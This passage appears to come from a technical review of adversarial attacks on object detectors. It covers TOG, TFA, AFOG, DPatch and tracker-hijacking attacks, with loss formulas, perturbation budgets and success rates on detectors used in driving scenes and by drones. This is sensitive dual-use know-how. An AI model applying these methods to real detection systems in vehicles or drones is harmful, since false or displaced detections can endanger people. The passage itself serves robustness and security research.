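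The values of the loss terms somewhat exaggerate the imbalance between them, because the attack follows their gradients. YOLOv3 passes its raw outputs for the centre and the classes through a logistic function. With a location weight of 1, the loss has a slope of 0.15 with respect to the raw output for the centre, compared with 0.9 for "cat" and 0.8 for "dog". The slope for the position is therefore about a sixth of the slope for the new label, and this ratio grows as the class probabilities approach their targets.

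A shift of 0.3 cells is also short, about 10 pixels even on the coarsest grid, where a cell is 32 pixels wide. If the attacker moves the target from the middle of the image to 80% of its width, the centre falls in another cell and a different candidate becomes responsible for it. The old candidate then counts towards the no-object term, where its objectness of 0.9 adds 2.30 before weighting. If the new candidate starts with an objectness of 0.01, it adds 4.61 to the objectness term. For a long move, the loss therefore makes one box vanish and another appear, and the location term only adjusts the new box.

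### How the target list defines each attack

For the vanishing attack, Chow and colleagues use an empty target list. No candidate is then responsible for an object, so the objectness, location and class terms are zero and only the no-object term remains. Lowering that term pushes every candidate's objectness towards zero.

For mislabelling, they copy the detector's own output on the clean image and replace the labels. They could use any wrong labels, but they test two systematic choices. The most-likely target is the class with the second-highest probability for the object, which is "cat" in the example above. The least-likely target is the class with the lowest probability. If that class is "bus", with a probability of 0.001, the class term for the example rises from 3.91 to 8.62.

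The false list reuses the detector's own boxes, so the location term starts at zero and has no effect on the first step. It pulls a box back only after the perturbation has moved it. The objectness term helps keep the box in the output. Pick-Object-Attack has no such term, and when it failed on the most confident objects, the most common reason was that no box remained near the target. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, the follow-up by the same group, finds that TOG's mislabelling attacks barely changed the number of detections on the three detectors it examined, whatever the confidence threshold.

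For fabrication, Chow and colleagues take the detector's clean output as the list and maximise the loss against it instead of minimising it. This raises the objectness of candidates that should be empty, but it also lowers the objectness of the real detections and pushes their labels and boxes away from the correct values. The attacker specifies only what the output should differ from, and so can't choose the labels or positions of the false objects. The follow-up's untargeted attack uses an almost identical update, maximising the same loss against the correct objects.

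For fabrication, the follow-up maximises only the objectness loss against an empty list, which raises the objectness of every candidate, including those on real objects. With the cross-entropy loss above, the gradient with respect to a candidate's raw objectness score is proportional to its current objectness. New boxes should therefore tend to appear where the detector already had weak candidates, and their labels and coordinates come from those candidates.

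Other detectors have different loss terms, so the attack has to be adapted to each. *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks*, which ran a randomised experiment with TOG, used the following terms:

| Detector | Vanishing | Mislabelling | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | objectness | class | all, including box |
| SSD and RetinaNet | class, which includes background | class | all, including box |
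| Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN | objectness and class | class | all, including box |

These choices are narrower than the original formula, which uses the complete loss for mislabelling. Without a location or objectness term, the loss does not keep the relabelled box in place.

### Effects on accuracy

Chow and colleagues tested the attacks on the full test sets of PASCAL VOC and COCO, with an L∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8 levels) and ten steps. They attacked two versions of YOLOv3, one built on the Darknet53 image network and one on the smaller MobileNetV1, and two versions of SSD with different input sizes. The table gives the mAP in per cent.

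| Detector and dataset | Clean | Vanishing | Fabrication | Most-likely label | Least-likely label | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (Darknet53), VOC | 83.43 | 0.31 | 1.41 | 4.58 | 1.73 | 14.16 |
| YOLOv3 (MobileNetV1), VOC | 72.51 | 0.58 | 3.37 | 3.75 | 0.45 | 20.44 |
| SSD300, VOC | 78.09 | 5.58 | 7.34 | 2.81 | 0.78 | 31.80 |
| SSD512, VOC | 79.83 | 9.90 | 8.34 | 2.22 | 0.77 | 46.17 |
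| YOLOv3 (Darknet53), COCO | 54.89 | 0.51 | 5.89 | 7.02 | 0.90 | 12.73 |

Every attack that computes a separate perturbation for each image brings the mAP below 10%. Targeting the least-likely label produces a lower mAP than targeting the most-likely one in all five rows, but the success rates below suggest that distant labels are harder to impose.

The attacks also work on Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, with the same budget. In *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, its mAP fell from 67.37% to 0.14% under vanishing, 1.24% under fabrication, 2.14% with the most-likely labels and 1.44% with the least-likely ones. Each attack took about 1.6 seconds per image. The narrower fabrication loss seems to have helped on SSD, where the mAP fell to 0.57% and 0.50% for the two input sizes instead of 7.34% and 8.34%. This comparison is approximate because the clean accuracy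 of one of these detectors differed between the two studies.

The follow-up concludes that targeted attacks require little more time or distortion than untargeted ones. However, the experiment could hardly have shown a large difference, because every attack had the same budget and at most ten steps, and nearly all used the whole budget. Testing whether a chosen label needs a larger change would require finding the smallest budget at which each attack succeeds.

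*Adversarial Objectness Gradient Attacks in Real-time Object Detection Systems* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) also applies TOG to visible patches and to a third dataset, INRIA.

### One perturbation for all images

The last column of the table comes from a universal perturbation, a single pattern that the attacker adds to any image. Chow and colleagues trained it to make objects vanish. They made 50 passes through 12,800 training images, adding a small correction to the pattern for each image and keeping every value within the same budget of 0.031. Training took eight hours for the smaller YOLOv3 model. Adding the pattern to a new image takes 0.00136 seconds, while computing a separate vanishing perturbation for that image takes 0.37 seconds.

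The universal attack is much weaker, especially on SSD512, which kept 46.17% of its original 79.83% mAP. Chow and colleagues call it black-box because the attacker doesn't need the model to alter a new image. But computing the pattern required white-box access, since they used the gradients of the detector they attacked.

A universal perturbation is well suited to making all objects vanish because the target list is empty for every image, whereas a mislabelling attack has a different list of boxes for each image. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2022) argue in *Object-fabrication Targeted Attack for Object Detection* that differences in the scale, colour and position of objects make it hard for one perturbation to relabel them across many images.

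Chosen labels also appear to transfer poorly between detectors, though the evidence is one photograph of a person on a bicycle. Chow and colleagues computed several perturbations on SSD300 and tried them on SSD512. The perturbation that made both objects vanish on SSD300 also did so on SSD512. The most-likely label attack, which had turned the person and bicycle into a dog and a horse on SSD300, failed on SSD512, and the least-likely one, which had turned both into a bus, produced additional false objects.

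### How often objects received the chosen label

*Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* measures targeted success directly by counting the objects that received the chosen label on a correctly placed box. It separately counts those that received any wrong label on such a box.

On all five detectors tested, attacks with least-likely targets gave almost 100% of objects a wrong label but gave fewer than 80% the chosen label. More than a fifth of the wrong labels were therefore not the ones the attacker had chosen. The gap was smaller with most-likely targets.

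The mAP does not show this gap. The success rates count objects one at a time, although TOG's target is a complete list. They cannot be used to calculate the share of images in which every label was right, because all the objects in an image share one perturbation and their failures may be related.

In *GLOW*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2024) used TOG to generate context-aware attacks and measured how its success depends on the chosen label. They used word vectors to rank labels absent from the image by how close in meaning they were to the objects in it. The attack had to relabel one large, confidently detected object.

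| Chosen label | TOG success rate, COCO | TOG success rate, PASCAL VOC |
|---|---|---|
| Distant in meaning | 64% | 67% |
| Intermediate | 75% | 77% |
| Close in meaning | 87% | 82% |

These rates come from a budget of 30 levels, nearly four times the one Chow and colleagues used, yet the attacker still failed on about a third of distant labels. Success also required an IoU above 0.3 with the true box and a combination of labels that plausibly occurs in one scene. Distant labels are more likely to look out of place, so some of the failures may be cases where the detector reported the chosen label but the scene failed the plausibility check.

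### Any box in the formula, the original boxes in the experiments

TOG's formula doesn't require the target boxes to come from the detector's own output. An attacker could write a target list that moves a car's box 200 pixels to the left, doubles its width, or adds a pedestrian to an empty road. But the published mislabelling attack copies the boxes from the clean output and changes only the labels, so the experiments show control over labels at existing positions but not over the coordinates.

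The follow-up builds this restriction into its measure of success by requiring a relabelled box to overlap the original, so moving a box far enough would count as a failure even if the attacker intended it. *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks* also keeps the original box when it changes a label. Bao and colleagues come closer to choosing a position, because their method can take a requested label and estimate where such an object would normally be. But they search only among boxes the detector has already found, since a free choice could put a large box where there is no object.

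TOG's general formula would accept a target list that includes a new object. Zhang and colleagues state that TOG cannot be applied directly to images without objects, because it works by relabelling existing detections, but this limit belongs to the mislabelling attack rather than the general formula. Relabelling experiments do not show whether ten small steps could produce a new object.

AFOG, a newer attack from the same laboratory, extends the approach to transformer-based detectors. *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) tests it on twelve such models, but does not test whether it can make them output boxes at chosen coordinates. The attack learns which regions of the image to change most and has a general version, a vanishing version and a fabrication version. With a perturbation budget of 0.031 and ten iterations,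 these reduced the mAP of one DETR model from 42.1% to 4.1%, 4.5% and 9.8% respectively.

AFOG's fabrication version has a more specific target than TOG's. It sets the target score to 1 for each of the detector's predictions, including those with low confidence. Each false object in the target therefore has a label and a box, but both come from the detector. Yahn and colleagues report mAP, which does not show whether those particular boxes appeared.

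Wu and colleagues' attack on YOLOv3 and YOLOv4 controls where a new box appears by confining the perturbation to a region the attacker draws on the image. The attack raises the product of objectness and class probability, and its loss has no term for box coordinates. With a perturbation budget of 8 levels and a region of 64 × 64 pixels, it produced a new box in about 90% of images within 30 iterations.

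This success rate comes from the version of the attack that accepts any label. It counts an image if at least one extra object appears, even if the new box does not match the drawn region. Wu and colleagues describe the boxes as appearing "at desired locations", but the rate does not measure how accurately the attack places them. They also varied the region's proportions while keeping its area roughly constant and found no clear effect on the success rate, but they did not use this test to measure whether a wide region produces a wide box.

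An earlier attack, *DPatch* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2018), included chosen coordinates in its loss. It trained a small visible patch so that a detector would detect a chosen class at the patch and nothing else. The target list contained one entry, with the patch's position, width, height and the chosen label. In a test on Faster R-CNN, the detector gave a patch the chosen label, "bike", but did not locate it accurately. The class loss fell to about zero after roughly 100,000 training iterations, while the box loss was still comparatively high after 200,000.

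This is some evidence that coordinates are harder to control than labels, even when the target box surrounds the altered pixels. It is limited because the two losses have different scales, so their values do not show how far the box was from its target. Liu and colleagues also had little reason to improve the box's position, because they wanted to disable the detector and judged the patch mainly by how much it lowered mAP.

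## Making a detector report a chosen object that is not there

Relabelling attacks need a detection to start from. If the detector finds nothing on an empty road, Pick-Object-Attack has no boxes to build its mask from, and TOG's mislabelling attack has no labels to replace. An attacker who wants the detector to report a pedestrian there has to make it produce a new box and label that box "pedestrian".

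Relabelling can also fail when an object is present. Zhang and colleagues measured the success of relabelling attacks on COCO by class pair and found that the attacks often turned a car into a bus but almost never into a sheep. Sun, Zhang and colleagues report the same weakness in *Targeted context attack for object detection* and trace it to attacks that simply maximise the target's class score. Bao and colleagues had more success with dissimilar labels, but under easier conditions.

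### Copying an object's features from a guide image

In the targeted feature space attack (TFA), which Zhang and colleagues first posted in 2022 and revised in 2024, the attacker supplies a victim image to alter and a guide image that contains the object the detector should report, such as a dog. TFA changes the victim image until the detector's internal features resemble those of the dog. These features are grids of numbers, called channels, that the network computes before it outputs any boxes. Different channels respond to different patterns.

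Most of the guide image is not dog, so TFA needs to know which features matter. It computes two sets of weights from the guide image and keeps them fixed. The class attention weight measures how much each channel contributes to the detector's confidence in the target class:

$$w^c_i = \max\left(\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{m,n}\frac{\partial y^t}{\partial v^g_{imn}},\; 0\right)$$

Here $v^g_{imn}$ is the value of channel $i$ at position $(m,n)$ in the guide image, $H$ and $W$ are the grid's height and width, and $y^t$ is the confidence score for the target class $t$. A channel gets a large weight if raising its values would increase the confidence score for a dog, and a weight of zero if raising them would lower that score.

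The spatial attention weight is the guide's own feature value with negative values set to zero, $w^s_i = \max(v^g_i, 0)$, because features tend to be stronger on objects than on background. The loss multiplies both weights by the difference between the two images' features:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_i \left| w^c_i \, w^s_i \cdot \left(v^{adv}_i - v^g_i\right)\right|^2$$

Suppose a channel has a class weight of 0.5. At one position the guide's value is 4 and the victim's is 1, which adds (0.5 × 4 × 3)² = 36 to the sum. At another position the values are reversed, which adds (0.5 × 1 × 3)² = 2.25. The gap is 3 at both positions, but it adds 16 times as much where the guide's feature is stronger. Positions where the guide's value is zero or negative have no effect on how the loss changes the victim image.

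The spatial weight responds to everything in the guide image. If a person stands next to the dog, the person also produces strong features, and only the class weight can reduce their influence. Each channel has a single class weight, so the class weight cannot separate the dog from the person in a channel that responds to both.

TFA lowers the loss with the same kind of signed steps as TOG. Zhang and colleagues used 80 steps of 1 level each, with a budget of 16 levels. A pixel value can therefore reach the limit in 16 steps, which leaves 64 steps in which it can reverse direction. The paper's formulas add the perturbation to the original image, which keeps every change within the budget, but its pseudocode adds the perturbation to the previous altered image, which would let the changes build up past the budget. This is probably a notation error, but it matters for anyone reproducing the success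 rates.

The loss contains no box, objectness score or label, so TFA relies on the detector's later layers to turn the copied features into a detection, as they did for the guide image.

### How often the chosen object appeared

Zhang and colleagues tried each of eight target classes on 1,000 images from COCO, and each of six classes on 1,000 images from BDD100K, a dataset of driving scenes. This gave 8,000 attempts per detector on COCO and 6,000 on BDD100K. They used one guide image per class. An attempt succeeded if the detector reported the target object with a confidence of at least 0.5.

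No earlier targeted attack had the same goal, so the comparison uses adapted versions of two relabelling attacks, TOG and CAA. CAA is a context-aware attack that builds on TOG. The adapted versions raise objectness and the target's class score together in the detector's output. The table gives the average success rates in per cent.

| Attack | Faster R-CNN, COCO | YOLOv5, COCO | Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | YOLOv5, BDD100K |
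|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOG, adapted | 17.2 | 0.2 | 60.9 | 0.2 |
| CAA, adapted | 21.6 | 26.9 | 69.4 | 24.4 |
| TFA | 42.1 | 99.8 | 90.5 | 98.3 |

On YOLOv5, TFA almost always produced the chosen object. On Faster R-CNN with COCO images, it failed more often than it succeeded, with success rates from 27.2% for a cow to 55.7% for a cat. The differences between classes may partly come from the eight guide photographs used. With other guide images, the success rate for a dog ranged from 50.4% to 58.7%, compared with 46.3% in the main test. Zhang and colleagues found that guides that clearly showed the whole object worked best.

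Real objects probably did not inflate the high rates on driving scenes, even though the target classes there include people, trucks and buses. The attack's formal definition excludes targets that the detector already reports. TOG's rate of 0.2% on YOLOv5 also suggests that real trucks and pedestrians did not count as successes, although the rate could also be low because TOG's perturbation erased them.

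### Do objectness and class gradients conflict?

TOG almost always fails on YOLOv5, which is the strangest result in the table. Zhang and colleagues point out that YOLOv5 computes objectness and class scores in the same output layer, and suggest that the changes needed to raise each score may conflict. Faster R-CNN computes them in different layers, so an attack could optimise them separately. This explanation is a conjecture, since they report no gradient measurements.

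Raising objectness conflicts with raising a class score only if the pixel changes that increase one decrease the other. Sharing an output layer does not by itself cause this, because YOLOv5 outputs objectness and each class score as separate numbers that can both be high at once. The same conflict could also occur in Faster R-CNN, whose two stages use the same image features.

Even a real conflict need not stop the attack. Let $g_o$ and $g_c$ be the gradients of the objectness loss and the class loss with respect to the pixels. A small step of size $\alpha$ against their sum changes the objectness loss by about

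$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{obj}} \approx -\alpha\left(\|g_o\|^2 + g_o \cdot g_c\right)$$

The dot product $g_o \cdot g_c$ is negative when the gradients conflict, but the objectness loss rises only if the product is below $-\|g_o\|^2$. One score can therefore get worse only if the other's gradient is longer as well as opposed. Signed steps change the exact condition, but the relative size of the gradients still matters.

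The relative size of the objectness and class gradients depends on how the attacker writes the loss. Suppose a background candidate has an objectness of 0.001 and a probability of 0.1 for "dog", both computed with logistic functions. If the loss uses the scores themselves, its slopes with respect to the raw outputs are 0.001 × 0.999 ≈ 0.001 for objectness and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the class. The class term is then 90 times as steep, and the attack may hardly raise objectness. If the loss uses the logarithms of the scores, the slopes are 0.999 and 0.9. An attack could therefore fail because of an imbalance that is unrelated to sharing a layer.

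The confidence threshold is another possible cause. YOLOv5 multiplies objectness by class probability, so a candidate with 0.7 for both has a confidence of 0.49 and falls below the threshold of 0.5. In Faster R-CNN, the final confidence is the class probability alone, so 0.7 would be enough.

CAA's results also count against a general conflict. Its adapted version raises the same two scores in the same layer, yet it succeeded in 26.9% of attempts on YOLOv5 with COCO images, slightly more than on Faster R-CNN. Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022), in *Phantom Sponges*, had even less trouble raising both scores. Their attack slows YOLO detectors down by flooding NMS with false candidates. For each candidate below the confidence threshold $T$, it minimises

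$$\ell = T - (\text{objectness} \times \text{target class score})$$

A single perturbation targeting "car" raised the average number of YOLOv5 candidates above the threshold from 80 to 19,200 per driving image. Shapira and colleagues found that any class could be the target. However, they used a threshold of 0.25 and limited the perturbation's Euclidean length instead of the change to each pixel value, so the two budgets are not directly comparable. Wu and colleagues' attack on YOLOv3 and YOLOv4 also raised the two scores together.

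Another way to avoid a conflict is to raise the scores one after the other. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) designed stickers that make YOLOv2 report stop signs. Their attack first raises a box's objectness to 0.2, then raises only the probability of "stop sign". The detector kept boxes with a confidence above 0.1, so at an objectness of 0.2, a class probability above 50% was enough. With several stickers on a wall and a cupboard, YOLOv2 reported stop signs in 25% to 79% of the frames, depending on the video. Eykholt and colleagues call these results preliminary and did not compare the two-stage loss with one that raises both scores together.

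A proper test of the conjecture would include that comparison. An experimenter could rerun the adapted TOG on the same images and record the angle between the two gradients at every step on both detectors, then repeat the attack in three versions: with the gradients scaled to equal length, with objectness raised first, and with the opposing part of each gradient removed. If conflict is the cause, the gradients should oppose each other more often on YOLOv5 than on Faster R-CNN, and removing the opposing parts should help more than equalising the lengths. If equalising the lengths is enough, the cause was an imbalance between them. If none of the versions works, the experimenter should look at the threshold or at which candidates the attack selects.

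### Success at smaller budgets

A budget of 16 levels is twice what Chow and colleagues allowed for TOG. Zhang and colleagues repeated TFA on COCO with five budgets:

| Budget (levels out of 255) | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8% | 48.3% |
| 8 | 8.0% | 96.1% |
| 12 | 26.6% | 99.6% |
| 16 | 42.1% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 51.0% | 99.9% |

With a budget of 8 levels, TFA put the chosen object into YOLOv5's output almost every time but failed in 92% of attempts on Faster R-CNN. By interpolation, Faster R-CNN would need a budget of about 19 levels to match YOLOv5's success rate at 4 levels. Whether an attacker can add a chosen object with a barely visible change therefore depends heavily on the detector. The table does not show why. Zhang and colleagues suggest that YOLOv5's features are easier to change, but the two detectors also turn features into boxes differently.

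The attention weights matter most where the attack is difficult. Zhang and colleagues removed them one at a time, using a budget of 16 levels for Faster R-CNN and 8 for YOLOv5. A larger budget would have hidden the differences.

| Weights in the loss | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3% | 90.9% |
| Spatial only | 29.0% | 94.0% |
| Class only | 32.0% | 94.8% |
| Both | 42.1% | 96.1% |

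Without weights, TFA alters the victim image so that the detector's features for the whole image match those for the whole guide image. This version still beat both adapted attacks on YOLOv5, so most of TFA's advantage there comes from matching features rather than from the weights. On Faster R-CNN, the two weights together raised the success rate by 15.8 percentage points, nearly twice the sum of their separate effects. The gain varied widely by object. The success rate rose from 6.7% to 32.3% for a teddy bear, but only from 30.0% to 35.9% for a car.

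### One perturbation for many images

A fabricated object does not depend on what the image already contains, so the same perturbation might work on many images. Zhang and colleagues built a universal perturbation by going through the victim images repeatedly and updating it after each one. They then added it to 200 new images. The table gives the success rates on COCO in per cent, including the rates for a universal relabelling attack.

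| Universal attack | Faster R-CNN, images used to build it | Faster R-CNN, new images | YOLOv5, images used to build it | YOLOv5, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOG, relabelling | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| TOG, adapted to fabricate | 23.9 | 22.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| CAA, adapted to fabricate | 29.0 | 29.8 | 27.3 | 26.2 |
| TFA | 41.6 | 42.6 | 85.0 | 78.8 |

Zhang and colleagues' comparison of TFA with relabelling varies both the goal and the method. The two TOG rows give a cleaner comparison because their methods are nearly the same. On Faster R-CNN, changing the goal from relabelling to fabrication raised TOG's success rate from 0.6% to 23.9%. This supports the claim that one perturbation can fabricate an object across many images more easily than it can relabel existing objects. On YOLOv5, both versions of TOG failed.

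The universal results also show a weakness in the main experiment. Any universal perturbation is a valid perturbation for each image within the same budget, so an attack tailored to one image should be able to do at least as well. Yet on Faster R-CNN, the adapted TOG succeeded more often with a universal perturbation (23.9%) than with tailored ones (17.2%), and so did CAA. TFA shows the same pattern for some classes, such as car, where its success rate was 57.2% with the universal perturbation and 35.9% with tailored ones.

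The tailored attacks evidently stopped before they reached the best perturbations. Each had 80 updates, while the universal perturbation gets 1,000 updates in one pass through 1,000 images. Zhang and colleagues gave every method the same number of steps, which is fair in one sense, but 17.2% underestimates what TOG can do on Faster R-CNN, and TFA's 42.1% is also too low.

When Zhang and colleagues increased the contrast of TFA's universal perturbations, the rough outlines of a bird, a cat and a person became recognisable, so each perturbation is partly a faint picture of its object. They tested the perturbations only on the detector they had used to compute them. Shapira and colleagues found that their universal perturbation did not transfer even within the YOLO family. When computed on YOLOv5, it left only about ten candidates above the threshold on YOLOv3 and five on YOLOv4.

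### Where the new object appears

TFA's success rate measures whether the chosen object appears, regardless of where. It does not require any IoU with a target box, so a dog in the wrong corner counts as a success. An attack can also count as a success if it adds other objects or removes the original detections. In one example from the ablation, the versions with fewer weights produced extra objects or misplaced the dog, while the full version produced a single dog in the right place. This suggests that position control is possible, but one example is not enough to estimate how often it works.

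The guide image determines the intended position, because the loss compares features at the same grid positions in both images. If the dog is on the left of the guide, the detector should therefore report a dog on the left of the victim image. An attacker might be able to choose the box by moving or resizing the dog in the guide. Testing this would require trying a range of positions and sizes and measuring the IoU between each requested box and the reported box.

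Other fabrication attacks control position just as indirectly. The stickers of Eykholt and colleagues make the detector report a stop sign roughly where someone puts them. The attack by Shapira and colleagues has one loss term that shrinks all boxes and another that preserves the original detections. The second term pushes the false cars towards the sides of the image, where real objects are less common, but the attacker does not choose their coordinates.

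Position matters because a false object in an implausible place is easy to dismiss. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025), a study of attacks on traffic light detectors, leaves fabrication out of its experiments because fabricated objects yield implausible predictions. It also classes fabrication as untargeted, and focuses on making detectors report red lights as green and green lights as red.

Recent robustness tests do not measure where the false objects appear either. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of SSD whose class scores can change only by a limited amount for a given change in the image. TOG's fabrication attack lowered this version's mAP from 56.6% on clean images to 41.4%, while a standard SSD fell from 78.7% to 1.9%.

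Attackers who can tamper with training can choose the region more directly. *ODPure* (2026), a study of defences against backdoors, describes "object generation" attacks, in which a trigger in the image makes the detector report a false object with a label and a box in a specified region. Because the attacker has trained the model to respond this way, these attacks do not show that a small perturbation could make an ordinary detector output the same box.

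## Moving or resizing a box while the label stays correct

A detector can give an object the right label and still cause errors in the software that uses its output. If a car's box is too far to the left, a self-driving system may place the car in the next lane. If the box is too small, the system may overestimate the distance to the car. TOG's loss has a location term, but the TOG experiments kept the original boxes, so the evidence on moving and resizing boxes comes from other attacks.

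### How far a box has to move

Suppose a box of width $w$ and height $h$ moves sideways by a distance $s$ smaller than $w$. The old and new boxes share an area of $(w-s)h$ and together cover $(w+s)h$, so the height cancels out:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{w-s}{w+s}$$

When a box of width $w$ shifts horizontally by $s$, its IoU with the original box falls to 0.5 when $2(w-s) = w+s$, which gives $s = w/3$. For any IoU threshold $\tau$, the required shift is $w(1-\tau)/(1+\tau)$. A diagonal move requires a smaller shift in each direction because it reduces the overlap in both dimensions. If a box shrinks within its original outline, its IoU equals the fraction of the original area that remains.

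| IoU threshold | Sideways shift (share of width) | Diagonal shift (share of width and of height) | Shrinking (share of area lost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 18% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 14% | 7% | 25% |
| 0.95 | 2.6% | 1.3% | 5% |

An IoU below 0.5 with the true box shows that the reported box is wrong, but not that it is where the attacker wanted it. Showing that requires comparing it with the requested box, and even this comparison can mislead when the requested move is short. If the attacker asks for a shift of a third of the box's width, the unmoved box already has an IoU of 0.5 with the target. If the attacker asks for half the width, a box that moves by only a sixth of the width reaches an IoU of 0.5 with the target, enough to count as a successful attack. Its IoU with the true box is still 5/7, or about 0.71, so it would also count as a correct detection. A more informative measure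 would be the distance the box moved as a share of the distance requested.

### A shift attack that can succeed by deleting the box

Zhu, Su and colleagues (2021), in *You Cannot Easily Catch Me*, tested an attack that tries to shift boxes sideways by changing small patches of the image. Its loss adds up the horizontal outputs of all candidates that the detector could report as the target object:

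$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}} = \sum_i \text{IoU}(b_i, b_t)\, R_x(b_i)$$

Here $b_t$ is the target object's box, $b_i$ is a candidate box and $R_x$ is the detector's horizontal offset for that candidate. The IoU weights concentrate the attack on the candidates closest to the object. Lowering the sum pushes them all in the same direction, but the loss has no target position and no term that preserves the label or confidence.

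An attack counted as successful if no box with the correct label had an IoU of 0.5 or more with the object. Moving the box far enough meets this criterion, but so does shrinking it, relabelling it or deleting it. In one photograph, two of the patch layouts that Zhu and colleagues compared made the person's box disappear, although the loss only pushed boxes sideways. In driving scenes, some of their successful attacks shrank the box. Since the success rate combines all these cases, it does not measure how well an attack controls the box's coordinates.

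Zhu and colleagues also measured how much of the object the patches had to cover for the attack to succeed on at least 95% of images. They compared the shift attack with one that hid the object from the detector, testing both on people in COCO photographs and cars in driving videos.

| Detector | Person: vanishing | Person: shift | Car: vanishing | Car: shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 9.4% | 13.9% | 4.7% | 8.0% |
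| Mask R-CNN | 9.7% | 14.1% | 4.7% | 7.9% |
| SSD | 6.4% | 8.8% | 3.9% | 7.9% |
| YOLOv3 | 5.6% | 8.3% | 2.8% | 11.7% |

The shift attack needed about 1.4 to 1.5 times as much patch area as the vanishing attack for people and 1.7 to 4.2 times as much for cars, even though its success criterion is easier to meet. Every successful vanishing attack would also count as a successful shift, so the extra area must come from the loss. At least with patches of this kind, moving a box's coordinates far enough takes a larger change than lowering its score.

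Zhu and colleagues describe the driving test as shifting a car to the wrong lane, but a much smaller shift can bring the IoU below 0.5. Moving a box sideways by a third of its width, without resizing it, already lowers its IoU with the original box to 0.5. For a car 1.8 metres wide, seen from behind, that is 0.6 metres on the road, while a traffic lane is usually about 3 metres wide or more.

### Small displacements that mislead a tracker

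A much smaller displacement can matter when a tracker processes the detections. Self-driving systems use trackers to link an object's boxes across video frames and estimate its speed and direction. Trackers tolerate brief gaps, so erasing a box for a few frames usually has little effect.

*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that exploits this tolerance. It makes the detector replace an object's true box with a similar one slightly to the side. The tracker matches the false box to the same object and calculates that the object is moving in that direction. When the attack stops, the tracker's estimate may have drifted too far to match the object in its real position. In tests on recorded driving clips, shifting the box for a few consecutive frames was usually enough, while erasing the object for the same number of frames usually failed.

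The tracker also limits how far the box can move, because it treats a false box that overlaps too little with the object's predicted position as a different object. The attacker must therefore move the box in a chosen direction and by a distance within a certain range, which is a more specific requirement than an IoU below 0.5. However, Jia and colleagues counted success by whether the tracker lost the object, not by how close the false box came to its intended position.

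As with a long move under TOG's loss, the attacker has to make one box vanish and another appear. The same change to the image also has to give the new box the right shape.

In *ControlLoc*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that the earlier attack often failed to do all this. Their own attack misled the tracker in 98.1% of attempts on average, about four times the earlier attack's rate, and in 77.5% of tests with a real car. Jia and colleagues reported near-perfect results, but they assumed that the patch had already fooled the detector in the frames under attack, and producing such a patch appears to be the hard part.

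Changing a box's size can also mislead a tracker. A drone that follows a person may keep its distance by holding the person's box at a constant size, so it flies closer if the box shrinks. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) used a patterned umbrella to shrink the box, which drew several drones, including commercial models, towards the person. In its test on individual frames, the attack succeeds only if the tracker outputs a confident box that is small enough and lies entirely within the umbrella. Deleting the box therefore counts as a failure, so this is a better test of control than the one for sideways shifts, although it accepts any size below the limit. The attack targets a tracker that follows one object selected in advance, and its pattern is large and visible, so it does not show what a faint perturbation could do to an ordinary detector.

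### Do class and location gradients conflict?

Ma and colleagues attribute the earlier attack's failures to its loss, which sums a confidence term and a location term. They found that no weighting of the two terms worked well, and concluded that the terms' gradients interfere with each other. Their version first adjusts confidence until the false box is in the output and the true one is gone, and only then adjusts the false box's position and shape. Its success supports handling the two goals separately. But they describe the interference as an excessive gradient from one term holding back the other, which could mean that the gradients differ in size rather than point in opposite directions.

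Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, examined the gradients of the class and location losses on SSD. They defined a separate attack for each loss:

$$A_{\text{cls}}(x) = \arg\max_{x'} \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}(x') \qquad A_{\text{loc}}(x) = \arg\max_{x'} \mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}}(x')$$

The altered image $x'$ can differ from the original $x$ by no more than the perturbation budget. The losses compare the detector's output with the true labels and boxes, so both attacks are untargeted.

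With a single step and a budget of 8 levels, the class attack and the location attack each made both the labels and the boxes less accurate. Zhang and Wang plotted the two gradients against each other and found that they differed in size and agreed only partly in direction. This is weaker than a conflict, in which the gradients would oppose each other.

For an attacker who wants to move a box and keep its label, agreement between the gradients is also a problem. Let $g_c$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the class and location losses. A small step $\alpha g_l$, which makes the location worse, changes the class loss by about

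$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} \approx \alpha\, g_l \cdot g_c$$

If the dot product is positive, the step that moves the box also lowers the correct label's score. This could explain why some of the shift attacks by Zhu and colleagues made the detector miss the person.

*Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (Dong, Wei and Lin, 2022) ran the same two attacks on its own version of SSD. *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (Choi and Tian, 2022) added a third attack, on objectness, and tested all three on YOLOv4. It used KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes, and the COCO images that show traffic-related objects. The table gives the mAP in per cent at an IoU threshold of 0.5, with an attack budget of 8 levels.

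| Detector and dataset | Clean | Class attack | Location attack | Objectness attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, PASCAL VOC (Zhang and Wang) | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | n/a |
| SSD, PASCAL VOC (Dong and colleagues) | 77.5 | 1.8 | 4.5 | n/a |
| SSD, COCO (Dong and colleagues) | 42.0 | 0.4 | 1.8 | n/a |
| YOLOv4, KITTI (Choi and Tian) | 80.1 | 70.5 | 69.4 | 24.3 |
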